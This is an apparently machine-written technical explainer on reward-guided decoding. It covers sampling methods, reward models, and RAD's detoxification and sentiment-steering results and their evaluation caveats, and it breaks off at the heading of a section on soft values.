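# Reward-guided decoding: steering a language model's output with a separate expert model at inference time

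## How a language model chooses its next token, and where control can enter

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model's text as the model generates it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In reward-guided decoding, a second model, called the expert model, scores the candidate tokens or the continuations they might lead to, and those scores shift the probabilities before the next token is chosen. The base model, which writes the text, keeps the same weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers have used these methods to make output less toxic, keep it to a given topic or mood, match it more closely to people's preferences, and keep it faithful to a source document. The more common way to get these results is to train the model further,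 which takes more work up front and builds the behaviour into the weights.

### From prefix to token

At every step the base model reads the prefix, meaning the prompt together with whatever part of the response already exists, and returns one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

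$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Adding 1 to a single logit, however, multiplies that token's odds against each other token by about 2.7. An expert's score can therefore steer the output by changing individual logits.

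Suppose the prefix is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only four words. The table shows made-up logits, their softmax probabilities, and how three common adjustments change those probabilities.

| Token | Logit | Softmax | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 0.657 | 0.867 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| cold | 2 | 0.242 | 0.117 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| delicious | 1 | 0.089 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.090 |
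| purple | −1 | 0.012 | under 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "hot" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "hot" about two times in three and "purple" about once in eighty. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A value below 1 widens the most probable token's lead, and a value above 1 narrows it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. "Hot" and "cold" add up to 0.899, so a p of 0.9 also keeps "delicious".

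Cutting off the tail matters more than the toy example suggests. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one. The model then conditions every later token on that mistake. A fixed k works poorly because it admits nonsensical tokens after "The capital of France is" and may exclude good ones after "The story begins with". The nucleus shrinks when the model is more certain and grows when it is less certain. Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling as the default in the deployed chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

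Greedy decoding has a different weakness in that it considers only the next token. Suppose the most probable word after "hot" has probability 0.3 and the most probable word after "cold" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "hot" and produces a pair with probability 0.657 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20, while the best pair starting with "cold" has probability 0.242 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once (two are enough here), so it finds the more probable pair. It works well in translation, where the input largely determines the output.

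In open-ended writing, searching for the most probable text often produces repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. Under greedy decoding, 74% of the passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 29% under beam search, 0.36% under nucleus sampling and 0.28% in human text. Newer models can still loop under greedy decoding. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, looped in 30% of its greedy responses to competition mathematics problems.

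The decoding rule alone can determine whether a text is good or bad. But all of these rules work from the base model's own probabilities, and a high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct". It doesn't separately measure whether a sentence is polite, on topic or supported by the document it summarises, so that information has to come from another source.

### Reward models

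One source is a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$ rating how well the response meets some aim. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its last layer, which produces logits, with a layer that outputs one number.

The training data are comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores:

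$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is a softmax over two candidates, with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the model assigns a 73% chance to the human's choice and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

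The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary. A response that scores 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1.0 on another. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The scores are also noisy because people disagree about which response is better. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the people who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other people 70% of the time. Such a model therefore disagrees with a person's choice in roughly three comparisons in ten, and a decoder that uses its scores at every token inherits those errors.

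### Changing the weights instead

The usual use of a reward model is in training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first: the developer continues training the language model on example responses of the desired kind. Reinforcement learning may follow, commonly with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm in which the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the weights move in small, limited steps towards whatever scored well. The aim is to maximise

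$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The penalty, with weight λ, keeps the model in the region where the reward model is still accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

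Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a simpler way to optimize the same objective. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss with $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward (they write β for λ), so it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. This works because the ideal solution has a known form, the original distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward. Guided decoding can be seen as an attempt to sample from something like that distribution without training the base model.

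### What each method needs access to

These approaches differ in how much of the base model a user must be able to reach, which in practice often decides the matter.

Prompting needs only text in and text out, so it works with any commercial chatbot. But small changes to a prompt can shift the results considerably, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Beyond Tokens*. Best-of-N also needs only text. It writes N full responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Rafailov and colleagues found it a strong competitor, with gains that levelled off at about 128 responses in their dialogue test, but judged it impractical even for moderate N because every query requires generating N responses.

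Guided decoding needs the logits, or at least the probabilities of the leading candidates, at every step, so it cannot be used with services that return only finished text. It can intervene before a response goes wrong, whereas best-of-N can only choose among complete drafts from the base model. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and the hardware to update them, but afterward generation takes no more compute than before. Guided decoding has to run the expert for every response, but it lets a user swap the expert or adjust its influence from one request to the next.

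### Controllability, faithfulness and perplexity

Controllability is how reliably and how finely a user can set a property of the output. Reliability is the share of texts that have the property when the user asks for it. Fineness is whether a half-strength setting produces a half-strength effect. Researchers measure fineness less often than reliability.

Faithfulness is whether the output contains only what its source supports. The source may be a document, a table of data, an image, or a decision the model made that the text is supposed to explain. Ouyang and colleagues measured one version of it on tasks such as summarisation, where the response should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made things up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. A faithful summary can still be false, because it may repeat an error in the original article, and silently correcting that error would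 make it unfaithful.

Any steering method can buy control by wrecking the prose, so papers usually report a measure of fluency next to it, most often perplexity. To compute it, a scoring model, preferably not the one that wrote the text, reads the text from the start and gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. If $q_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th token, a text of $N$ tokens has the perplexity

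$$\mathrm{PPL} = (q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_N)^{-1/N}$$

which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A perplexity of k means that the scoring model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Two perplexities from different scoring models aren't comparable.

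Lower perplexity is better only up to a point. Gibberish scores very high, but text can also be too predictable. In the GPT-2 experiment of Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.4, while text from greedy decoding, which looped in three passages out of four, had 1.5. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) adds that perplexity depends on text length and doesn't strictly track human judgements of quality. Perplexity also doesn't detect errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a class of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. If such a model predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence to which it gives very low perplexity but which it predicts incorrectly.

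Guided decoding pushes a model away from its most probable tokens, which tends to raise perplexity whether or not a reader would mind the change. In *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding a detectable signal in generated text, deliberately biasing the logits raised median perplexity from 4.2 to 9.6, an increase the paper treats as expected. A modest rise or no change in perplexity is therefore weak evidence of whether guidance has damaged the text. Human ratings are better evidence where a study has them.

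### From PPLM to reward models

The best-known early system for steering a large pretrained model with a separate expert is PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) presented in *Plug and Play Language Models*. Its expert was either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, while the GPT-2 model it steered had 345 million. PPLM changes the vectors that a transformer stores for each position and uses in later steps. At each new token, it estimates how likely the text is to have the desired attribute, then computes the gradient, the direction in which the stored vectors would have to move to make the attribute likelier. It moves them slightly in that direction, typically three to ten times, before computing the logits and sampling the token. To keep the text close to normal English, PPLM uses a KL penalty and blends the new probabilities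 with the original ones.

Human annotators judged 11% of plain GPT-2 samples to be on the requested topic. When PPLM steered the model and the best of several samples was kept, 52% were on topic. Perplexity rose from 39.9 to 44.0, and rated fluency fell only slightly, from 3.60 to 3.52 out of 5. Keeping the best of several unsteered samples raised the on-topic share to only 16%, so most of the gain came from the steering. PPLM requires access to the model's internals and repeated forward and backward passes for every token.

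Dathathri and colleagues also tested a simpler method, already a couple of years old, that reweights the output probabilities and leaves the model's internals alone. It performed clearly worse than PPLM, reaching 36% against 48% on topic and 19% against 61% on sentiment. They concluded that shifting the internal vectors was more effective.

Methods that adjust the output probabilities advanced largely through better experts. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts appeared in 2020 and 2021. FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts an attribute from the text so far, while GeDi and DExperts use small language models as experts. All three act on the output probabilities and need no gradients through the base model. From 2023 on, reward models took over much of the expert's role. *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards (Wu, 2025), cites Deng and Raffel (2023) and Khanov and colleagues (2024)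 as examples of reward-guided decoding. Deng and Raffel's system, Reward-Augmented Decoding, adjusts the token probabilities using scores from a reward model that reads text only from left to right.

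## Adding a reward to the next-token scores

The simplest way to use an expert is to score each likely next token with it and add that score, multiplied by a constant, to the token's logit. Deng and Raffel (2023) did this in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, and later papers still use their system, RAD, as a baseline.

### One decoding step

RAD repeats these steps for every token it writes:

1. The base model reads the prefix and returns its logits. RAD keeps the k tokens with the highest ones (20 or 50 in the main experiments).
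2. RAD appends each of those tokens to the prefix, which gives k slightly longer texts.
3. The expert reads each text and returns a reward ρ between 0 and 1.
4. RAD adds βρ to each token's logit, where β is the guidance weight, and applies the softmax to the k sums.
5. RAD samples a token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the prefix.

Deng and Raffel used a reward model built from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) as the expert in all their experiments. The model processes text only from left to right, so it can cache its computations for the prefix and process just one new token per candidate. Scoring k candidates still takes k evaluations at every step.

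Write $P(v)$ for the base model's probability of token $v$ and $K$ for the set of k candidates. Since $\exp(z_v)$ is proportional to $P(v)$, the new probability is

$$P'(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v + \beta\rho_v)}{\sum_{u \in K} \exp(z_u + \beta\rho_u)} = \frac{P(v)\,e^{\beta\rho_v}}{\sum_{u \in K} P(u)\,e^{\beta\rho_u}}$$

Adding βρ to a logit therefore multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. Here is a made-up case with three candidates:

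| Token | Base probability | Reward ρ | Multiplier at β = 2 | New probability, β = 2 | New probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.61 | 0.992 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 0.006 |

At β = 2, the expert and the base model both influence which token is chosen. B becomes more likely than A, but A is still chosen three times in ten. At β = 10, the expert almost entirely determines the choice. Token C loses a little probability even at β = 2, although its reward is higher than A's, because B gains so much.

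As with logits, only differences between rewards matter. For any two candidates $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{P'(a)}{P'(b)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\; e^{\beta(\rho_a - \rho_b)}$$

so if every candidate is equally bad, RAD leaves the choice exactly as it was. And an expert that measures something unwanted, such as toxicity, will serve just as well with its sign reversed.

The rule also has a justification that Deng and Raffel didn't give. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, proved that a formula of this form is the best possible trade between a high score and closeness to the base model. For RAD's rewards, the quantity to maximise over all distributions $p$ on the candidates is

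$$\sum_v p(v)\,\rho_v \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P)$$

with $P$ rescaled to sum to 1 over the candidates. Substituting the definition of $P'$ turns this expression into $-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P')$ plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $p = P'$. This is the objective that PPO pursues in training, with 1/β in the place of the penalty weight λ. The difference is that RAD solves it afresh for one token at a time, while PPO is after whole responses. The two coincide only if the reward of a prefix correctly forecasts what the finished text will be worth.

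### Large weights and a fixed shortlist

In the example, β = 10 was enough to decide the outcome because the made-up rewards were far apart. Real rewards are usually closer together and need a larger β. Deng and Raffel used values up to 300 to reduce toxicity on GPT-2 and up to 500 on larger models. After "The meeting was", for example, almost any of the twenty most likely words leaves the text about equally harmless, so the expert will give them similar scores. If two candidates differ in reward by 0.01, β = 2 changes their odds by 2%, β = 100 multiplies them by 2.7, and β = 300 multiplies them by 20.

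The same weight has a much larger effect on a candidate whose reward stands out. Suppose a slur's reward is 0.3 below that of its rivals. At β = 100, its odds against them shrink by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. A large β therefore shifts the odds only slightly among words with similar rewards, but it practically rules out the worst ones.

It also magnifies the expert's mistakes. RAD's toxicity expert had a mean squared error of 0.0147 on test comments, or a typical error of about 0.12, which is far larger than the small differences that guidance often depends on. The method probably still works because all the candidates share the same prefix, so much of the error is the same for each of them and cancels out.

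No value of β can bring back a token outside the top k. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) makes this explicit by giving those tokens a logit of −∞, so their probability is zero whatever multiplier the reward applies. As β grows without limit, RAD picks the candidate with the highest reward, and the base model only supplies the shortlist. This protects the prose, since an expert that doesn't account for grammar can't force in an absurd word. But if all k candidates are bad, RAD must still choose one of them.

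### Training the expert on unfinished texts

A reward model of the usual kind scores complete responses. RAD's expert has to score texts that break off anywhere, so Deng and Raffel trained it on every prefix of every training text. They used texts with a human label $\hat r$ between 0 and 1 for the amount of the attribute present, not the pairwise comparisons behind InstructGPT's reward model. For a text of $l$ tokens, with $r_t$ the expert's prediction after the first $t$ of them, the loss is

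$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{S_l}, \qquad S_l = \frac{l(l+1)}{2}$$

Each prefix is weighted in proportion to its length. In a ten-token text, $S_l$ is 55, so the one-token prefix gets 1/55 of the weight (about 2%) and the complete text gets 10/55 (about 18%). The last five prefixes get 73% in total. This makes sense because the opening word of a comment is weak evidence of whether the comment will turn out to be an insult, so a heavy penalty for a wrong guess at that point would mostly add noise.

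Many training texts begin the same way and end differently. Troshin and colleagues show that the lowest-loss prediction for the shared beginning is then the weighted average of those texts' labels. "You are such a" opens both compliments and abuse, so its ideal score lies between theirs. The average covers the endings people wrote in the training data, which may differ from those the base model would write. A score can also drop merely because the text stops in the middle of a word. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) raises this problem for partial responses in general.

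### The detoxification test

Deng and Raffel's main experiment used RAD to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They trained the expert on a public dataset from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, containing two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The prompts were 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. An automatic classifier had rated all of these openings non-toxic. For each prompt the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens.

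The classifier was Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. The perplexities come from GPT-2 XL, a larger model.

The comparison included the decoding methods PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, and three methods that change GPT-2's weights. DAPT continues training the model on non-toxic text, PPO trains it with the toxicity score as a reward, and *Quark* (2022) fine-tunes it on text labelled by how well that text scores.

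| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 24.0% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| DAPT (trained) | 0.270 | 9.3% | 31.2 |
| PPO (trained) | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark (trained) | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 0.211 | 2.6% | 12.7 |
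| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

At β = 30, RAD is about level with Quark on both toxicity and perplexity. At β = 100, its toxicity is well below that of any trained model, and its perplexity is still lower than PPO's. The trade-off is worse between 100 and 300, where toxicity falls by another 0.05 but perplexity rises by more than 6 points and the text becomes more repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs drops from 0.81 to 0.76, compared with 0.85 without guidance. At β = 100, widening the shortlist from 20 candidates to 50 hardly affects toxicity, which is 0.146, but raises perplexity to 19.0. Evidently, 20 candidates include enough harmless ones when the prompt is harmless.

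Troshin and colleagues confirmed RAD's reported figures when they reran it in 2024, getting 0.149 at β = 100 and 0.099 at β = 300. They also compared guided text with the base model's normal output using MAUVE, which measures how closely one collection of texts resembles another, with 1 the best score. MAUVE was 0.96 at β = 10, 0.93 at β = 100 and 0.69 at β = 300, so the output stays much like GPT-2's usual writing under moderate guidance but not at the strongest setting.

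The comparison with the other methods is less reliable. DExperts has a perplexity of 32.4, far above the unguided 11.3. However, *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the same perplexities for GeDi and PPLM as Deng and Raffel do, but gives 25.6 for unguided GPT-2 Large. The older decoding methods' figures therefore probably come from a sampling setup in which unguided GPT-2 scored about 25. If so, DExperts raised perplexity by about a quarter, compared with about a fifth for RAD at β = 100. RAD still seems better. Troshin and colleagues ran DExperts and a faster, one-pass version of RAD under the same sampling rule on 1,000 prompts, at a range of strengths, and the RAD variant balanced toxicity and fluency better.

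PPO and Quark have a different problem. An older version of Perspective scored their outputs, and Jigsaw retrains the classifier from time to time, sometimes without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* and found 11,676 toxic ones, down from 21,744 in the original release. One detoxification method's average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, even though its output had not changed.

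Deng and Raffel therefore rescored the other methods in May and June 2023. They left PPO and Quark at their 2022 values, reasoning that both had been trained directly on Perspective's scores and would have become different models under a new version. Because the drift was mostly downward, the old scores probably make the two look more toxic than they would have on the 2023 scale. But PPO and Quark also had an advantage, since they were evaluated with the same classifier they were trained on. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) reran both and reported worse scores, 0.288 for PPO and 0.237 for Quark. Because the baselines vary this much, the table supports only the conclusion that RAD was in the same range as the trained models of its day.

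RAD's evaluation is also somewhat circular. Its expert learned from comments that Jigsaw collected and had people label, and Jigsaw's Perspective classifier then graded the output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They warn that, with this kind of overlap, agreement between the expert and the classifier shows that both follow the same labelling scheme, not necessarily that the text is less harmful. They also collect evidence that Perspective misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge and flags people who quote or answer abuse. If the expert made the same errors, this evaluation would not detect them.

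The test was also easy because every prompt was harmless. Ko and colleagues tried RAD with Llama-2-7B as the base model on the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, which contains openings that reliably provoke toxic text. Without guidance, 97% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation among 25, and at β = 500 half still did.

### Steering sentiment

The second experiment steered GPT-2 Large towards positive or negative sentiment. Deng and Raffel trained a new expert on Amazon product reviews and SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and a separate classifier, DistilBERT, classified the outputs. The task is easy from neutral prompts. Half of the unguided continuations were positive, and RAD raised this to 95% at k = 20 and β = 30, within a percentage point of DExperts and Quark.

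Working against the prompt is harder. The table gives the share of continuations that the classifier judged positive.

| Method | Negative prompts, steering to positive (higher is better) | Perplexity | Positive prompts, steering to negative (lower is better) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unguided | 0% | 11.4 | 99.1% | 11.4 |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 25.8 | 36.0% | 45.9 |
| PPO (trained) | 43.1% | 15.2 | 32.2% | 15.5 |
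| Quark (trained) | 46.6% | 14.5 | 27.5% | 14.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 43.9% | 16.7 | 50.0% | 17.8 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 60 | 53.2% | 25.1 | 44.8% | 25.5 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 30 | 52.3% | 25.0 | 36.2% | 26.5 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6% | 39.2 | 28.8% | 40.1 |

Deng and Raffel call RAD's performance comparable to that of the trained methods. This is fair for steering from negative to positive, where RAD reaches the highest positive share of any method, though at a high perplexity. But it is generous for steering from positive to negative, where Quark lowers the positive share to 27.5% at a perplexity of 14.7 and RAD comes close only at a perplexity of 40.1. Some of this gap may be due to the grading, because PPO and Quark both trained against the DistilBERT classifier used as the grader, while RAD's expert shared only a training dataset with it.

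These results also show that the size of the shortlist limits how far the reward can steer the text. With 20 candidates, doubling β from 30 to 60 lowers the positive share only from 50% to 45%. Keeping β at 30 and allowing 50 candidates lowers it to 36%. After a positive opening, the words that would make the text negative are often not among the 20 most likely, so the model can't choose them however high β is. The size of the shortlist hardly mattered for reducing toxicity, where harmless words were plentiful.

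### Larger base models and mismatched tokenizers

A single expert can in principle guide any base model. Deng and Raffel tested this by attaching the same small toxicity expert to Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Guidance worked about equally well on all four. For the largest model, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.232 at β = 100, while perplexity rose from 10.4 to 12.3. At β = 500, toxicity fell to 0.133, but perplexity rose to 28.6.

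However, β = 100 cut toxicity by only 31% on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 61% on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel attribute the difference to mismatched tokenizers. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large share one, so a candidate token from the base model is also a token for the expert. LLaMA's tokenizer splits text differently. The base model may divide "unfriendly" into "un" and "friendly", while the expert divides it into "unf", "riend" and "ly". When the base model proposes "un", the expert scores a text that ends in a fragment that was rare in its training data, which distorts the reward. Deng and Raffel recommend taking the expert from the same family as the base model.

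Later results are consistent with that advice but don't prove it. Troshin and colleagues guided Llama-2-7B with an expert built from TinyLlama, a small model with the same tokenizer, and reached 0.123 at β = 100. Ko and colleagues, apparently using the original GPT-2 expert, got 0.217 for RAD on the same base model at the same β. But TinyLlama has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, so some of the improvement may come from a better expert rather than from matching tokens. The two teams also used different sampling settings.

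Mismatched vocabularies remain a problem with newer models. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies guidance to LLaDA, a language model that fills in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Between 45% and 55% of LLaDA's tokens have no counterpart in the vocabularies of Qwen3 and Llama-3, the families on which developers build many reward models. The paper blanks out the unmatched tokens in the expert's input, and guidance still beat best-of-N. Best-of-N avoids the mismatch because it converts each finished draft to plain text, which the reward model then splits into its own tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) offers a more general solution. It converts a model's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, without changing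 the distribution over texts, so that models with different tokenizers can combine their predictions.

### What newer tests use

RAD's results date from 2023, and its base models were modest even then. The test has changed little since. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Yidou-Weng and colleagues still detoxify GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts and score it with Perspective. They have added outputs of 1,000 tokens, a model that writes captions for images, and a DPO-trained baseline, which has a toxicity score of 0.180 against 0.152 for their own decoding method. Their table also keeps an old score of 0.363 for GeDi, which Deng and Raffel had rescored at 0.242. Ko and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave well, and its average maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts was still 0.727. Their method, which applies RAD's formula but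 takes the score from the base model's own internal representations, lowered this to 0.234.

Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will need a different classifier. Nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new methods on the same scale, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on the service will no longer be reproducible. Troshin and colleagues have already repeated their evaluation with a toxicity classifier whose weights are public. Its absolute scores differ from Perspective's (RAD at β = 100 gets 0.072 instead of 0.149), but the methods compare with one another in much the same way.

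## What an unfinished text should be worth

RAD's expert scores a text that breaks off right after the candidate token. The obvious score for a complete response is its reward, but it is less obvious how to score an unfinished one, because the reward depends on words the model hasn't written yet. An exact score exists, but calculating it takes far too much computation. Most other token-by-token methods use RAD's formula or a similar one, and differ mainly in what they substitute for the exact score.

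### The exact rule

The derivation starts with whole responses. The aim is the one that PPO pursues, a high reward and a small KL divergence from the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution over responses $y$ to the prompt $x$. The argument that justified RAD's formula for a single token also works for whole responses, and the best distribution is

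$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This optimum keeps much of the base model's bias. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the user's rewards for these responses are 1 and 2, the optimum at β = 1 still produces the left-leaning response 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 makes 69% of the responses neutral.

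In these formulas β always multiplies the reward, so a larger β means stronger steering. Wang and colleagues and the DPO paper instead use β for the weight on the KL penalty, which is 1/β here, so a larger β in their formulas means weaker steering. Other papers write the penalty weight as η or α, or the multiplier as λ or w.

To sample from $\pi^*$, a decoder needs the probability that it gives to each next token. Let $s$ be the prefix and $v$ a candidate token. The probability of $v$ after $s$ is the total probability of all responses that begin with $s$ and then $v$, divided by the total for all responses that begin with $s$. The base model's probability of a response is the probability of $s$, times that of $v$, times that of the continuation $c$. The first factor is the same for every candidate and drops out, which leaves

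$$\pi^*(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s) \sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s,v)\, e^{\beta r(s,v,c)}$$

The sum is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over everything the base model might write after $v$. Taking its logarithm and dividing by β gives the soft value of a prefix:

$$V_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid s\big], \qquad \pi^*(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{\beta V_\beta(s,v)}$$

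This is RAD's rule with the soft value in place of ρ, so RAD's procedure would sample from the best distribution over whole responses if its expert returned soft values and it considered the full vocabulary. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a known result from reinforcement learning. It also interprets the soft value as the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty for the remaining tokens, that any model can achieve from this point on. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the penalties for individual tokens add up to the penalty for the whole response, so working token by token does not in itself make the result worse.

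When β is close to zero, the soft value is the mean reward of the possible continuations. As β grows, it rises towards the highest reward any of them can reach. For small β, it is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance of the reward, so a prefix whose continuations vary in reward is worth more than their mean reward.

The sum is too large to compute exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, it has about $10^{94}$ terms. A decoder could sample some continuations and average $e^{\beta r}$ over them, but at high β rare successes dominate the average. Suppose one continuation in 20 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At β = 10 the soft value is 0.70, but a sample of 20 continuations has a 36% chance of containing no success, which would make the estimate 0.

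Researchers keep looking for substitutes for true values because of the potential gain. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) compare token-level guidance with drawing complete responses from the base model and rejecting unsuitable ones. If the best distribution doubles the probability of the right token at every step, rejection can take around $2^H$ drafts for a response of $H$ tokens. With true values, the work for token-level guidance grows roughly in proportion to $H$. Recent work on training faces the same obstacle. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a token-level training loss with the right optimum, but computing it requires the soft value at every prefix, which final rewards alone don't provide.

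### The mean, the maximum and the soft value

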